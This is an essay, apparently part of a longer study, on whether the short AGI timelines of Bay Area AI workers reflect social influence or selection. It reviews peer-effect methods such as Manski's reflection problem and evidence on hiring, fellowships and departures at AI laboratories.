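Instead of studying friendships, a researcher might ask whether people's forecasts follow the average forecast around them. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) showed that this comparison has a separate problem, even if there are no hidden differences between groups.

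In his simplest model, a person's belief has two parts. One is the average belief in her group multiplied by a weight that measures social influence. The other depends on her own circumstances, such as the evidence she has seen. Suppose everyone in the Bay Area has seen the same evidence, everyone elsewhere has seen different evidence, which they all share, and the two groups' average probabilities of AGI within five years are 60% and 30%, respectively. Here are three ways to account for those averages.

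| Weight on the local average | Bay Area: influence + evidence | Elsewhere: influence + evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| 0.9 | 54 + 6 = 60 | 27 + 3 = 30 |

All three fit perfectly. If the weight is zero, the Bay Area's evidence is worth 30 points more than the evidence elsewhere. If the weight is 0.9, it is worth only three points more, and people have magnified that difference tenfold by listening to one another. The group average equals the weight times that same average, plus the evidence, so it equals the evidence divided by one minus the weight. The researcher knows only the average, and for any weight below one, some amount of evidence will produce that average.

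Manski called this the reflection problem. In his 2006 lecture he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

The problem is easier to solve if circumstances vary within each place and also differ on average between places. If some Bay Area workers have access to unreleased models and others don't, and access is rarer elsewhere, a researcher can compare people without access in the two places. Both groups have the same evidence, but those in the Bay Area have more colleagues who have been impressed by unreleased models. If access were equally common in both places, the groups wouldn't differ in this way, and comparing them wouldn't reveal social influence. Manski found that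 the method works only when the characteristics that define groups are moderately related to those that directly affect belief.

Even then, the researcher must already know whose opinions influence the people being studied. Manski proved that researchers cannot infer this from behaviour alone. The city, her employer, her housemates or strangers she follows online might influence a newcomer. If a researcher assumes the city influences her when the strangers do, the calculation can still produce a plausible-looking estimate.

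In *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025), peer effects cannot be identified when everyone in a network can influence everyone else, because the first person to adopt a behaviour exposes all the others at once. Bay Area researchers who read the same few blogs and group chats are close to that situation. The order in which people adopt the behaviour can supply the missing information, but only if no hidden factor affects both the order and the ties between people. Applying this to AI timelines would require finding out when each person shortened theirs.

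Recruiting more respondents also helps less when they influence one another, because their answers are partly redundant. Ogburn shows how to calculate the number of independent answers that such a sample is equivalent to. If the answers of 200 Bay Area workers have an average correlation of only 0.05 with one another, they are equivalent to about 18 independent answers as evidence of how living there tends to affect people. If answers elsewhere were equally correlated, the margin of error for a comparison of two groups of 200 would grow from the 6 points calculated earlier to about 19.

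### One-way friendships

Some researchers have looked for a pattern that influence would produce but homophily wouldn't. The best-known attempt, *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007), examined body weight. It used data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study whose participants had named a close friend so that staff could keep track of them. The network contained 12,067 people, with measurements from 1971 to 2003.

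When a participant's named friend became obese, the participant's chance of becoming obese rose by 57%. When the two had named each other, it rose by 171%. When only the friend had named the participant, it did not rise by a statistically meaningful amount. Christakis and Fowler argued that a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both friends equally, regardless of who had named whom, while influence should mainly affect the person who did the naming, because people imitate those they esteem. To account for homophily, they controlled for whether the friend was already obese at the previous examination.

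The method would be easy to apply to timelines. Many newcomers would name a well-known researcher as a friend, but few of those researchers would name them in return. If the newcomers' forecasts followed the researchers' forecasts more closely than the reverse, that would seem to be evidence of influence.

*The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons, 2010) raised two objections that apply here. One is that the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the effect depended on who named whom as a friend. The 57% estimate had a margin of error from 6% to 123%. The estimate for friends who named the person but were not named in return was 13%, with a margin that seems to have run from minus 28% to 68%. Each estimate falls within the other's margin.

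The other objection would stand even with perfect data. Suppose everyone names the person most similar to them as a friend. The friend a newcomer names is then her closest match. Anyone who names her without being named in return is less like her than that friend, or she would have named them instead. When two people name each other, each is the other's closest match, so these pairs tend to be especially alike. Similarity alone would therefore produce the order that Christakis and Fowler found: mutual friends first, then friends the person named, then friends who named the person. Lyons points out that the same holds if people name whoever lives nearest, so shared environment can produce the pattern too.

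Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people each, in which nobody influenced anybody. A sound method would have given a negative estimate of influence in about half the runs, but this one did so in 4,010. The difference between the two directions should also have been positive in about half the runs, but it was positive in about 77%. The method went wrong because the people named differed in their hidden trait from those who named them, and the trait affected the outcome more strongly at some levels than at others.

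Christakis and Fowler defended their work in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011). They accepted that their model assumes its variables capture all homophily, but doubted that the two conditions hold to any great extent in real social life. They noted that the same ordering had appeared for many behaviours and in a second data set. They also cited other researchers' simulations, in which their type of regression detected influence well even when people chose friends on a hidden trait.

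They may be right about body weight in a Massachusetts town, but both conditions look likely among AI workers. The people whom newcomers name would tend to be senior, well connected and early to take AGI seriously, so they would differ from the newcomers in many ways that no survey records. And a little extra trust in trend lines may matter far more to someone who is undecided than to someone who is already 90% sure.

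Knowing how far apart friends live doesn't separate selection from influence either. Christakis and Fowler found that friends who lived hundreds of miles apart were as alike in obesity as friends who lived close together, and took this as evidence against a shared local environment. Lyons thought it suggested that the friends had been alike from the start. If an engineer in San Francisco and her friend in London had equally short timelines, their agreement could be read in the same two ways.

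### Matching people who look alike

Another approach is to record so much about people that little remains hidden. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) did this with 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*. They studied who adopted Yahoo Go, a mobile service, in the months after its July 2007 launch.

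They paired each user who had a friend on the service with a user who had none. In one version they chose the second user at random. In the other they used 46 characteristics, including location, type of phone and the kinds of web pages they read, to find someone who had been about equally likely to have a friend on the service. If the paired users were alike, any remaining difference in take-up would be due to the friend.

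In the first two weeks, people with at least one friend on the service were nine times as likely to join as the randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as the matched ones. For people with four or more such friends, comparison with random users gave an effect seven times as large as comparison with matched users. Over the whole period, Aral and colleagues calculated that influence could account for at most 49.8% of the take-up among people who had a friend on the service, and they attributed the rest to homophily.

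The random comparison exaggerated influence most in the early weeks, because the first people to join were unusually similar to one another. The first people to hold short timelines may have been unusually alike too. Friends also tended to join within two days of each other, which some earlier researchers took as a sign of influence, but once people were matched, similarity explained much of that timing too. Likewise, the timing of the shift to shorter timelines in November 2026 doesn't show that people persuaded each other.

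The 49.8% is a maximum, as Aral and colleagues say, because hidden similarities between friends probably remain. This holds only if those similarities push friends towards the same choice, which seems reasonable for a phone service. Timelines would be harder to study because people choose friends, jobs and cities based on what they expect from AI, whereas hardly anyone chooses friends because they use Yahoo Go. The researcher would also have to match people on what they were like before they moved. If San Francisco friends persuade a newcomer to read AI blogs, and the blogs shorten her timeline, matching her with another blog reader will hide some of her friends' influence, and the result will no longer be a maximum.

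Researchers usually cannot measure how much error remains after matching, but a Facebook experiment made this possible for one behaviour, sharing web links. The company had randomly hidden some notices that a friend had shared a link, which showed how much seeing a notice affected people's own sharing. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million non-experimental observations and tried to reproduce its result. Simple comparisons overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for commonly used variables such as demographics made little difference. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, and adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

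This is more encouraging than the proof by Shalizi and Thomas, but doesn't contradict it, because confounding that is possible in principle can be very small in practice. For timelines, the result suggests that adjusting for people's ages, degrees and job titles would remove almost none of the confounding, while adjusting for their earlier forecasts about AI and other technologies might remove a great deal of it. But Eckles and Bakshy warn against expecting the same success with rare or new behaviours, for which people have little relevant history. Most AI workers have probably never written down a dated forecast of AGI, whereas the Facebook users had shared thousands of links.

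### Modelling ties and beliefs together

Statisticians have also built models in which friendships and behaviour change together. The best known are actor-oriented models, which many researchers fit with a program called SIENA. The researcher needs data on everyone's friendships and beliefs from at least two dates. The model assumes that, between those dates, people had many small opportunities to add a friend, drop one or shift their belief slightly up or down. The program then estimates the tendencies that best reproduce the changes. The model attributes growing agreement to the choice of friends if it arose mainly because people with different forecasts stopped being friends, and to influence if it arose because existing friends moved closer together in their views.

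This improves on a single survey, and surveying movers repeatedly could supply the data. But two friends can grow closer in their views because the same hidden trait affects both, like the housemates who reached 60% in March and May. Shalizi and Thomas note that these models need strong assumptions about the mathematical form of people's choices, and must also assume that the recorded traits capture everything that matters. In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler criticize one such study of Facebook friends, which started with 1,600 people but had complete data for only 200. Its estimates were imprecise, and many of its models failed to converge on a solution. Christakis and Fowler were defending a rival method, but missing data would be a serious problem in the Bay Area too if doubters are more likely to leave.

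A newer idea is to infer the hidden trait from the friendships themselves. If people who trust trend lines tend to befriend one another, they will form clusters, so a person's position in the network will reveal something about how much she trusts trend lines. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that this can work if people belong to hidden communities that determine their chances of having a tie, or if they have positions in a hidden space and tend to befriend those nearby. The method also requires the effects of influence and the hidden trait to add up. Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, relaxed this requirement and applied the approach to secondary school teachers who seek advice from one another.

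*Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) likewise allows outcomes to depend on their causes in any way, but still has to assume structure in how ties form. That assumption can fail. A trait that affects forecasts but not friendships will stay hidden. And if people in Berkeley choose friends partly because they agree about AGI, the clusters will reflect the belief itself, so adjusting for them may remove some of the influence along with the homophily.

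Researchers can also look for an instrument, something that changes the friend's belief and can affect the newcomer only through the friend. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) uses this method because Shalizi and Thomas raised doubts about adjusting for recorded traits. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026), a study of smoking among pupils, illustrates the method. A pupil has a friend in another school year, and the friend has classmates whom the pupil doesn't know. If those classmates' parents smoke, the classmates may be more likely to smoke, and so may the friend. Any effect of the parents' smoking on the pupil's own behaviour should then have come through the friend.

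For timelines, the friend could work at a laboratory in London with colleagues the San Francisco engineer has never met. The weakness is that she can still learn their views without her friend's help, because they publish papers, post online and appear on podcasts she listens to. A pupil is much less likely to hear from the parents of strangers in another school year.

### Bounds

A researcher who can't find the exact answer can still rule some answers out. Manski recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. For the 1,000 workers, the unknown is how many of the 100 movers would have short timelines if they had stayed home. Without assumptions, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Since 60 of the movers have short timelines now, the effect of moving on that group is between a rise of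 60 percentage points and a fall of 40.

That range includes zero. Manski showed that, without assumptions, data on what people did and what happened to them can never rule out that their choice had zero effect.

If we next assume that moving to the Bay Area never lengthens anyone's timeline, the effect is between 0 and 60 points. If we also assume that the movers would have been at least as likely as the 900 others to have short timelines had they stayed at home, then at least 15 of them would have had short timelines anyway, which lowers the maximum to 45. The range still runs from the selection-only history, at 0, to the influence-only one, at 45. Even with two fairly strong assumptions, the researcher cannot tell how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from influence. The first assumption may not even be true, since laboratory life must make some newcomers more sceptical.

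Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. He applies the same reasoning to people who don't answer surveys. If only 50 of the 100 movers reply, and 30 of those 50 have short timelines, the number among all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 80. So few AI company staff replied to the Chicago survey that the range for the share holding any particular view would be nearly 99 percentage points wide.

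Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden trait would have to be to produce an apparent effect without any influence. Shalizi and Thomas give a formula for the case where every relationship is linear. The false effect is the product of three correlations: between the friend's trait and the friend's belief, between the two friends' traits, and between the newcomer's trait and her own belief. If these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, the friend will appear to have an effect of about 0.25 while having none. To attribute an effect of that size to influence, a researcher would need a reason to think that the hidden trait was weaker.

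The exercise can distinguish robust findings from weak ones. In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler describe Tyler VanderWeele's analysis of their results and some of their critics'. He judged the apparent spread of obesity and of quitting smoking to be reasonably robust to hidden traits and shared surroundings, and the spread of happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. Two critics had reported that acne, headaches and height also appear to spread, to show that this kind of regression can indicate contagion where there is none. A modest hidden factor could easily explain those results. But these judgments depend on how strong a hidden factor the reader considers plausible, and a trait that leads people to cross the world for a job in AI and also shapes what they expect from AI could have a very strong effect.

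Information from before the move would narrow the bounds for the 1,000 workers. Suppose the researcher learned that 30 of the 100 movers already had short timelines, as in the mixed history, and assumed that none of those 30 would have abandoned the belief if they had stayed at home. The maximum effect would fall from 45 points to 30. The minimum would still be zero, because the 30 who adopted the belief after moving might all have done so anyway. To raise the minimum, the researcher would need to know how the beliefs of similar people who stayed at home changed over the same years.

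## What is known about selection

Nobody seems to have recorded AI workers' timelines before they moved to the Bay Area, so the evidence about selection is indirect. It comes from an old comparison between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and from what employers and fellowships ask applicants. Some selection looks likely, but its size is almost unknown.

### Optimists who enter the field

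AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group behind the survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, makes the basic argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The group argues that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on factors such as general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. Someone who is hopeful about AI is more likely to make a career of it than someone who expects it to stall. Within the field, people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers would therefore be more optimistic than equally well-informed people outside the field, and AGI researchers would be more optimistic still.

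Temperament matters only to the extent that researchers base their forecasts on personal judgment rather than an explicit procedure that others could check. AI Impacts thought that judgment played a large part, and the 69-year gap between the dates researchers gave for tasks and for occupations suggests that it still did in 2023.

AI Impacts used the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From each prediction, AI Impacts estimated the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000.

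| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median forecast was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

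These figures describe opinion only up to about 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and come from a few dozen statements made over at least 12 years. The forecasters also volunteered their views. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, by AI Impacts, notes that people who make public predictions have shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly. AGI researchers who expected a long wait may therefore be underrepresented. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views, which is some evidence against a strong selection effect in who enters computing as a whole.

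AI Impacts warned that expertise could explain the gap, because people who work on AGI may know something that other AI researchers don't. It also listed wishful thinking, self-serving bias and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. It didn't list the influence of colleagues, though a researcher who expects AGI in 2050 could easily join an AGI project and come to expect it sooner because of the people there. All of these could contribute to the 18-year gap.

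AI Impacts suggested that selection probably accounts for no more than the whole gap, because most of the other explanations would also make AGI researchers' forecasts earlier. This limit could fail because of expertise, which AI Impacts accepted could move forecasts in either direction. If working on AGI teaches people how hard it is and adds five years to their forecasts, selection would have to make forecasts 23 years earlier to leave a gap of 18 years.

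Selection into AI as a whole can't explain why AI workers in the Bay Area differ from AI workers elsewhere, because a machine-learning professor in Toronto also chose to enter the field. Selection could explain the difference only through a further choice, such as joining a laboratory that is trying to build AGI or moving to the region where several such laboratories are. The comparison between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more relevant, but the published medians are not broken down by where the researchers lived.

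AI Impacts concluded that published predictions were probably decades too early, partly because so many came from optimists. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% were of AI or AGI researchers. AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, so the AGI researchers' date of 2033 looks more reasonable now. This weakens the claim that they were too optimistic, but not the claim that optimists were more likely to enter the field.

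### How a filter produces agreement

A calculation shows how much selection alone could affect when AI workers in San Francisco expect AGI. Suppose a large group of people are equally well informed about AI, and the dates they expect AGI differ only through temperament and chance. These dates follow a normal distribution with an average of 2040 and a standard deviation of eight years. Those who expect AGI before 2036 go to San Francisco to work on it, and everyone else does something else.

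The cutoff is half a standard deviation below the average, so about 31% of the people enter. To find their average, we divide the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff (0.352) by the share of people below it (0.309), multiply by the standard deviation, and subtract the result from 2040:

entrants' average = 2040 − 8 × (0.352 ÷ 0.309) ≈ 2031

The entrants expect AGI nine years earlier than the group they came from, though nobody has changed their mind. Their dates also vary less than the group's, with a standard deviation of only about four years. A visitor could easily mistake this agreement for the result of shared evidence or long discussion.

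The people who stay away forecast about 2044 on average, so a survey would show a 13-year gap between them and the entrants. The entrants' average is nine years earlier than the full group's, and the others' average is four years later. AI Impacts similarly noted about its own data that when the selected group is the smaller one, most of the distortion is in that group's forecasts.

Real filters are less strict than this one. If only a small share of people enter, and those who expect advanced AI before 2036 are ten times as likely to enter as those who expect it later, the entrants' average would be about 2033. If they were only three times as likely, the average would be between 2036 and 2037, and the gap with people who don't enter would shrink to about three and a half years. The effect of selection therefore depends heavily on how much a person's timeline influences each step towards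 a job in the Bay Area.

### Deciding to apply

Timelines could affect who applies through career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, a guide for people who might change careers to work on the risks of AI, argues in its first main section that AGI could arrive by 2030. The organisation's newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers. Readers who find that section unconvincing have little reason to follow the advice. Others may shorten their timelines because of the guide and then apply, like the hypothetical student in Toronto who read Berkeley blogs.

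Employers know that their reputation attracts a certain kind of applicant. In July 2025 OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, said the mission of building AGI appeals to candidates, and that "people want to work with like-minded people". He also described people who want to jump in at the deep end, which has more to do with temperament than with when they expect AGI. Attracting such people could still select for short timelines if bold people also tend to expect AGI sooner.

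Applying for a job at some AI companies often means being willing to move to the Bay Area. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff are based there and come to the office regularly, and the company offers help with relocation. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will arrive soon might be happy to work on AI but unwilling to move their family for a company whose purpose seems far-fetched. Some staff do live further away and come in for one week a month, so not every hire has to move.

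### What employers screen for

The leading laboratories openly screen for commitment to their missions. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says the company seeks people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI" and values alignment with its mission. The guide also recommends that candidates read the company's charter. Separate advice from OpenAI (2025) tells applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer about why they want to work there.

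Anthropic's application form included the question "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" The company told applicants that it valued the response highly (Willison, 2025) and didn't allow them to use AI to write it. A spokesperson explained that the company wanted to assess people's "genuine interest and motivations" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an interview. All Anthropic candidates have a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because the company suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them. A writer on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, said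 they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

None of these questions is about when AGI will arrive. A candidate who expects it in 2055 and thinks it will be the most important event in history could answer all of them well, while one who expects it in 2028 and mainly hopes to get rich might fail the culture interview. Someone who considers AGI a fantasy would have trouble explaining why they want to work at OpenAI, so the interviews probably screen out some people with very long timelines. They seem much less able to distinguish candidates who expect AGI in five years from those who expect it in fifteen. Interviewers may still ask about timelines or favor candidates who share theirs, but neither practice appears in these accounts.

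An older report from inside OpenAI also suggests that the company didn't require agreement about dates. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, described an annual vote in which employees guessed when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely. Half the laboratory thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035, while the other half expected it later or doubted that it would happen at all. But the staff did care about the mission. According to The Next Web's article on Hao's findings, *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), the charter had taken on "a quasi-religious quality".

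At most half of OpenAI's staff in early 2020 could have had short timelines, and the true share was probably much smaller. If most of the same people have short timelines today, at least some of them changed their minds after OpenAI hired them. Hiring believers would then not be enough to explain how common the belief has become, though it could still explain part of the difference from other places. The change wouldn't show that OpenAI caused it, because people elsewhere also shortened their timelines over the same years.

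### Fellowships and small safety organisations

Organisations that work on preventing AI disasters may select more strongly for concern about AI risk than the big laboratories do. When BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, asked such organisations about hiring, they said they wanted people who had engaged with AI risk seriously enough to explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who had ideally made career choices that reflected this conviction. These employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be dangerous would have to accept lower pay for work they consider less urgent than their colleagues do.

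Some people first come to the Bay Area for a fellowship. MATS, a ten-week research programme in Berkeley, says it wants applicants who are "genuinely committed" to making AI safe, not just looking for a general career in AI, and who are already familiar with how AI might cause a catastrophe. Much of the filtering therefore happens before fellows arrive, and studies that use fellowships as natural experiments would need to account for it.

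Even applicants for forecasting work don't seem to need a particular timeline. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes a track for people who study subjects such as AI timelines and are comfortable with uncertainty and probabilities. The mentors of one stream say their ideal candidate might resemble David Friedman or Robin Hanson, an economist well known for doubting that AGI is near. This is only one stream in one programme, but it suggests that a long timeline doesn't disqualify applicants. Short timelines could still be common among fellows, since people who think AI will be dangerous soon have more reason to apply now.

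### Who leaves

The best-documented departures from AI laboratories are of people who worked on the risks of very powerful AI, not of people who doubted it was coming soon. Fortune (2024) reported in August an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on these long-term risks had left within several months. People who choose such work presumably take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, so the staff who remained may have expected it later, on average, than the staff as a whole had before the departures.

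First-hand accounts of people leaving because they had stopped expecting AGI soon are hard to find, but that doesn't mean such departures are rare. A researcher who resigns because they think the company is endangering the world has a strong reason to tell the public, and newspapers have a strong reason to print it. A researcher who decides the technology is overrated may take another job without writing about why they left.

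Higher pay also draws people from one laboratory to another. In July 2025 Gizmodo described Meta's efforts to hire OpenAI's staff as a bet "that every missionary has a price", and reported that Daniel Gross, the head of another AI company, was also joining Meta. If the least committed employees accept such offers, OpenAI's remaining staff become more committed on average. But Meta is also based in the Bay Area, so a move between the two companies may not change the region's average level of commitment.

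Several modest selection effects can combine into a large one. In the invented figures below, people with short timelines make up a fifth of those qualified for a laboratory job. They are three times as likely as others to apply, somewhat more likely to pass the interviews, and half as likely to leave in any year.

| Stage | With short timelines | Others | Share with short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
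| Qualified people | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Apply (30% and 10%) | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Pass the interviews (80% and 60%) | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| Still there after three years (10% and 20% leave each year) | 35 | 25 | 59% |

The laboratory ends up with nearly three times the original share of believers, even though no interviewer asked about timelines and nobody changed their mind. Most of the increase comes from the decision to apply, the hardest stage for outsiders to observe. A laboratory could count the applicants it rejects, but nobody has a list of the people who considered applying and didn't.

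### Which arguments survive

Selection can also affect which arguments a community hears. A case for AGI within five years might have four steps: AI models will keep improving at their recent pace, success on tests will carry over to real work, AI will then speed up its own development, and shortages of chips and electricity won't stop it. Suppose 1,000 people start to consider this case, and at each step 60% of those still listening find the reasoning good enough to continue, while the rest lose interest and leave.

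Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a four-step argument, 60% of those who hear each step accept it, and anyone who rejects a step leaves. After the first step 600 remain, then 360, then 216, and 130 of those accept the last step. A survey of people who have "engaged with the arguments", meaning the 216 who heard all four steps, would find that 60% accept the whole case. But if all 1,000 had heard every step and judged each one in the same way, only 13% would have accepted the whole case.

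The believers would also have good reason to feel secure in their view. The 870 doubters rejected different steps of the argument, so they don't share an objection. One thinks progress will slow down, another thinks tests are a poor guide to real work, and a third expects a shortage of electricity. A believer can truthfully tell each doubter that most people who considered the same step found it convincing, even though almost nine in ten people reject the conclusion.

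Those who leave early also stop working on the question. An engineer who thinks the case for short timelines fails at the first step is unlikely to spend five years proving it, because the claim seems silly and other work is more interesting. Someone who accepts the case may well spend that long strengthening it, perhaps on a salary from an organisation set up to do so. The strongest sceptical case may therefore remain undeveloped, and newcomers to the Bay Area may find detailed arguments for short timelines but only brief objections, many with a prepared reply.

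This can mislead even a fair-minded newcomer who has no wish to fit in. She weighs all the arguments she can find and reaches the conclusion they best support, but the arguments are a biased sample. Her change of mind would be an effect of the place, because she would have heard different arguments in Toronto. However, that effect would be the result of selection among the people who came before her.

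It is difficult to tell from a survey how often people stop reading about AI safety because they are unconvinced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to measure how familiar safety researchers, other AI researchers and engineers are with AI safety research, and which arguments they find persuasive. Such a survey can show whether the people who know the arguments best are also the most convinced. But they would be if the arguments were good, and also if unconvinced people had stopped reading. One way to separate the two explanations would be to pay randomly chosen doubters to study the whole case.

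The people criticised have some good replies. The debate about AGI is decades old, and many people have looked for flaws on both sides, so it's less likely that everyone has missed an important objection. People can also make careers of scepticism. Sayash Kapoor spoke at the conference of AI insiders in Berkeley, and some outside critics have examined AI forecasts so closely that the publishers corrected them. And one side having developed its arguments further doesn't show that it's wrong. Biologists have worked out the case for evolution in far more detail than opponents have the case against it, partly because people who understand the evidence go into biology.

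### When good evidence does the selecting

People convinced by good evidence would also select themselves into the field. In the earlier calculation, everyone was equally well informed, so the entrants' early dates came from temperament and luck. Suppose instead that 31% of people have studied the evidence carefully and expect AGI in 2031, while the other 69% have not and expect it in 2044. The overall average is again 2040. If the people who studied the evidence move to San Francisco, a survey will find averages of 2031 there and 2044 elsewhere, exactly as before. Selection explains the entire gap in both cases, but the entrants are better informed than the others only in the second.

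The spread of the answers might help distinguish luck from shared evidence, since luck leaves more disagreement, but people can disagree for many other reasons. AI Impacts recognised the same difficulty when it wrote that if bias doesn't explain the gap between AGI researchers and others, one group must have additional information, and that this would be worth investigating.

Many people also come for reasons that have little to do with AGI. According to Axios, some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews before they apply to top AI companies. The founder of one interview-preparation company defended the expense on the grounds that a salary might rise by $200,000 as a result. Higher pay is a good reason to apply regardless of when someone expects AGI. Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff had no previous experience with machine learning, which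 suggests that the company recruits well beyond people who have thought about AGI for years.

A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Two former employees said that the interview had not previously included the question about money, though posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The company may have started to screen harder for commitment because it could no longer assume that applicants were committed.

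If so, belief in AGI probably influenced who joined these companies more when they were small and obscure than it does now. The early staff gave up safer careers for an idea that most of their colleagues thought eccentric, while a new engineer can join for the pay and prestige. Comparing the two groups would be informative if the companies had asked each new employee for an AGI timeline on the first day. If recent recruits arrived with ordinary views and later came to hold the same short timelines as the founders, selection at hiring could not explain those timelines.

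## What is known about belief change after arrival

Most of the direct evidence that the Bay Area changes people's minds is anecdotal. In January 2023, a forecaster published a list of reasons to doubt high estimates of the danger from AI. One was that people who move to the Bay Area tend to become more worried about AI, which the forecaster took as a sign of social pressure. Leading figures in the local AI safety community might treat belief in short timelines and a likely catastrophe as a mark of rationality. Newcomers who wanted their respect would then have a reason to be persuaded and to look for more arguments for those beliefs.

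The forecaster's suspicion came partly from taking part in a camp on rational thinking with links to the same community. The forecaster thought that removing people from their normal lives for long periods made them more open to strange ideas, right or wrong. Moving to another city for work also separates people from old friends, though less completely. But the forecaster didn't count newcomers or record what they thought before they came, and could easily have missed people who heard the arguments and carried on as before.

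The observation is also about risk, and timelines appear only in the proposed explanation. A person can decide that AGI is more likely to end in disaster while still expecting it in 2045, or can start to expect it sooner without worrying more.

An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, agreed that some social pressure existed but thought there was more pressure in the opposite direction everywhere else. Most people dismiss the idea that machines might overthrow humanity because it sounds like science fiction. The employee had needed time, and peers to talk to, before they could weigh the arguments properly. Someone else replied that the community's pressure could be concentrated on AI, and that its members might be better at resisting pressure from the rest of society than pressure from each other.

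A measured difference between places doesn't show which place is shifting people's beliefs. An engineer might put the chance of advanced AI soon at 50% if living in San Francisco and 30% if living in Toronto. People in Toronto are also influenced by those around them, so the 20-point difference could come from pressure in San Francisco to believe, pressure in Toronto to scoff, or some of each.

In another reply, a reader reported knowing several people in the Bay Area who worked in machine learning or startups and were even more sceptical than the forecaster. If any local pressure comes from one social circle, a study that compares cities will underestimate its effect on that circle, because many residents never meet its members. Another reader noted that surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 had all estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2060, while the AI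 safety community seemed to have become much more focused on short timelines. That would suggest a change within the community that the wider field didn't share. But the reader had no data on the community, its membership had changed over those years, and the surveys were too imprecise to rule out a fair amount of change in the wider field.

### Personal accounts

Individual histories vary. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk given in Oakland, begins with the speaker's first day in America, in 2008. Anna Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after the speaker for a couple of days, argued that the speaker should drop everything to work on AI risk. The speaker wasn't convinced but promised to think about it, and was still doing so when giving the talk years later. A researcher who interviewed the speaker a month after the conversation might have recorded no effect, while one who waited until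 the talk would have had to allow for everything that had happened in AI since 2008.

In *Thoughts on my 33rd birthday*, the blogger rememberlenny describes coming to believe in the enormous value of AGI and then, after nearly ten years in New York, accepting a job that required working in San Francisco. The belief came before the move, as it would under selection, but it was about AGI's importance rather than its timing. The post was written on moving day, so it can't show whether colleagues in San Francisco later changed when the blogger expected AGI to arrive.

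The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has explained more directly why a timeline changed. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, built an influential model of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), Cotra estimated in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of such AI by 2050, and in 2022 moved that date to 2040. Cotra attributed the change largely to thinking more and talking with people, rather than to events in the world.

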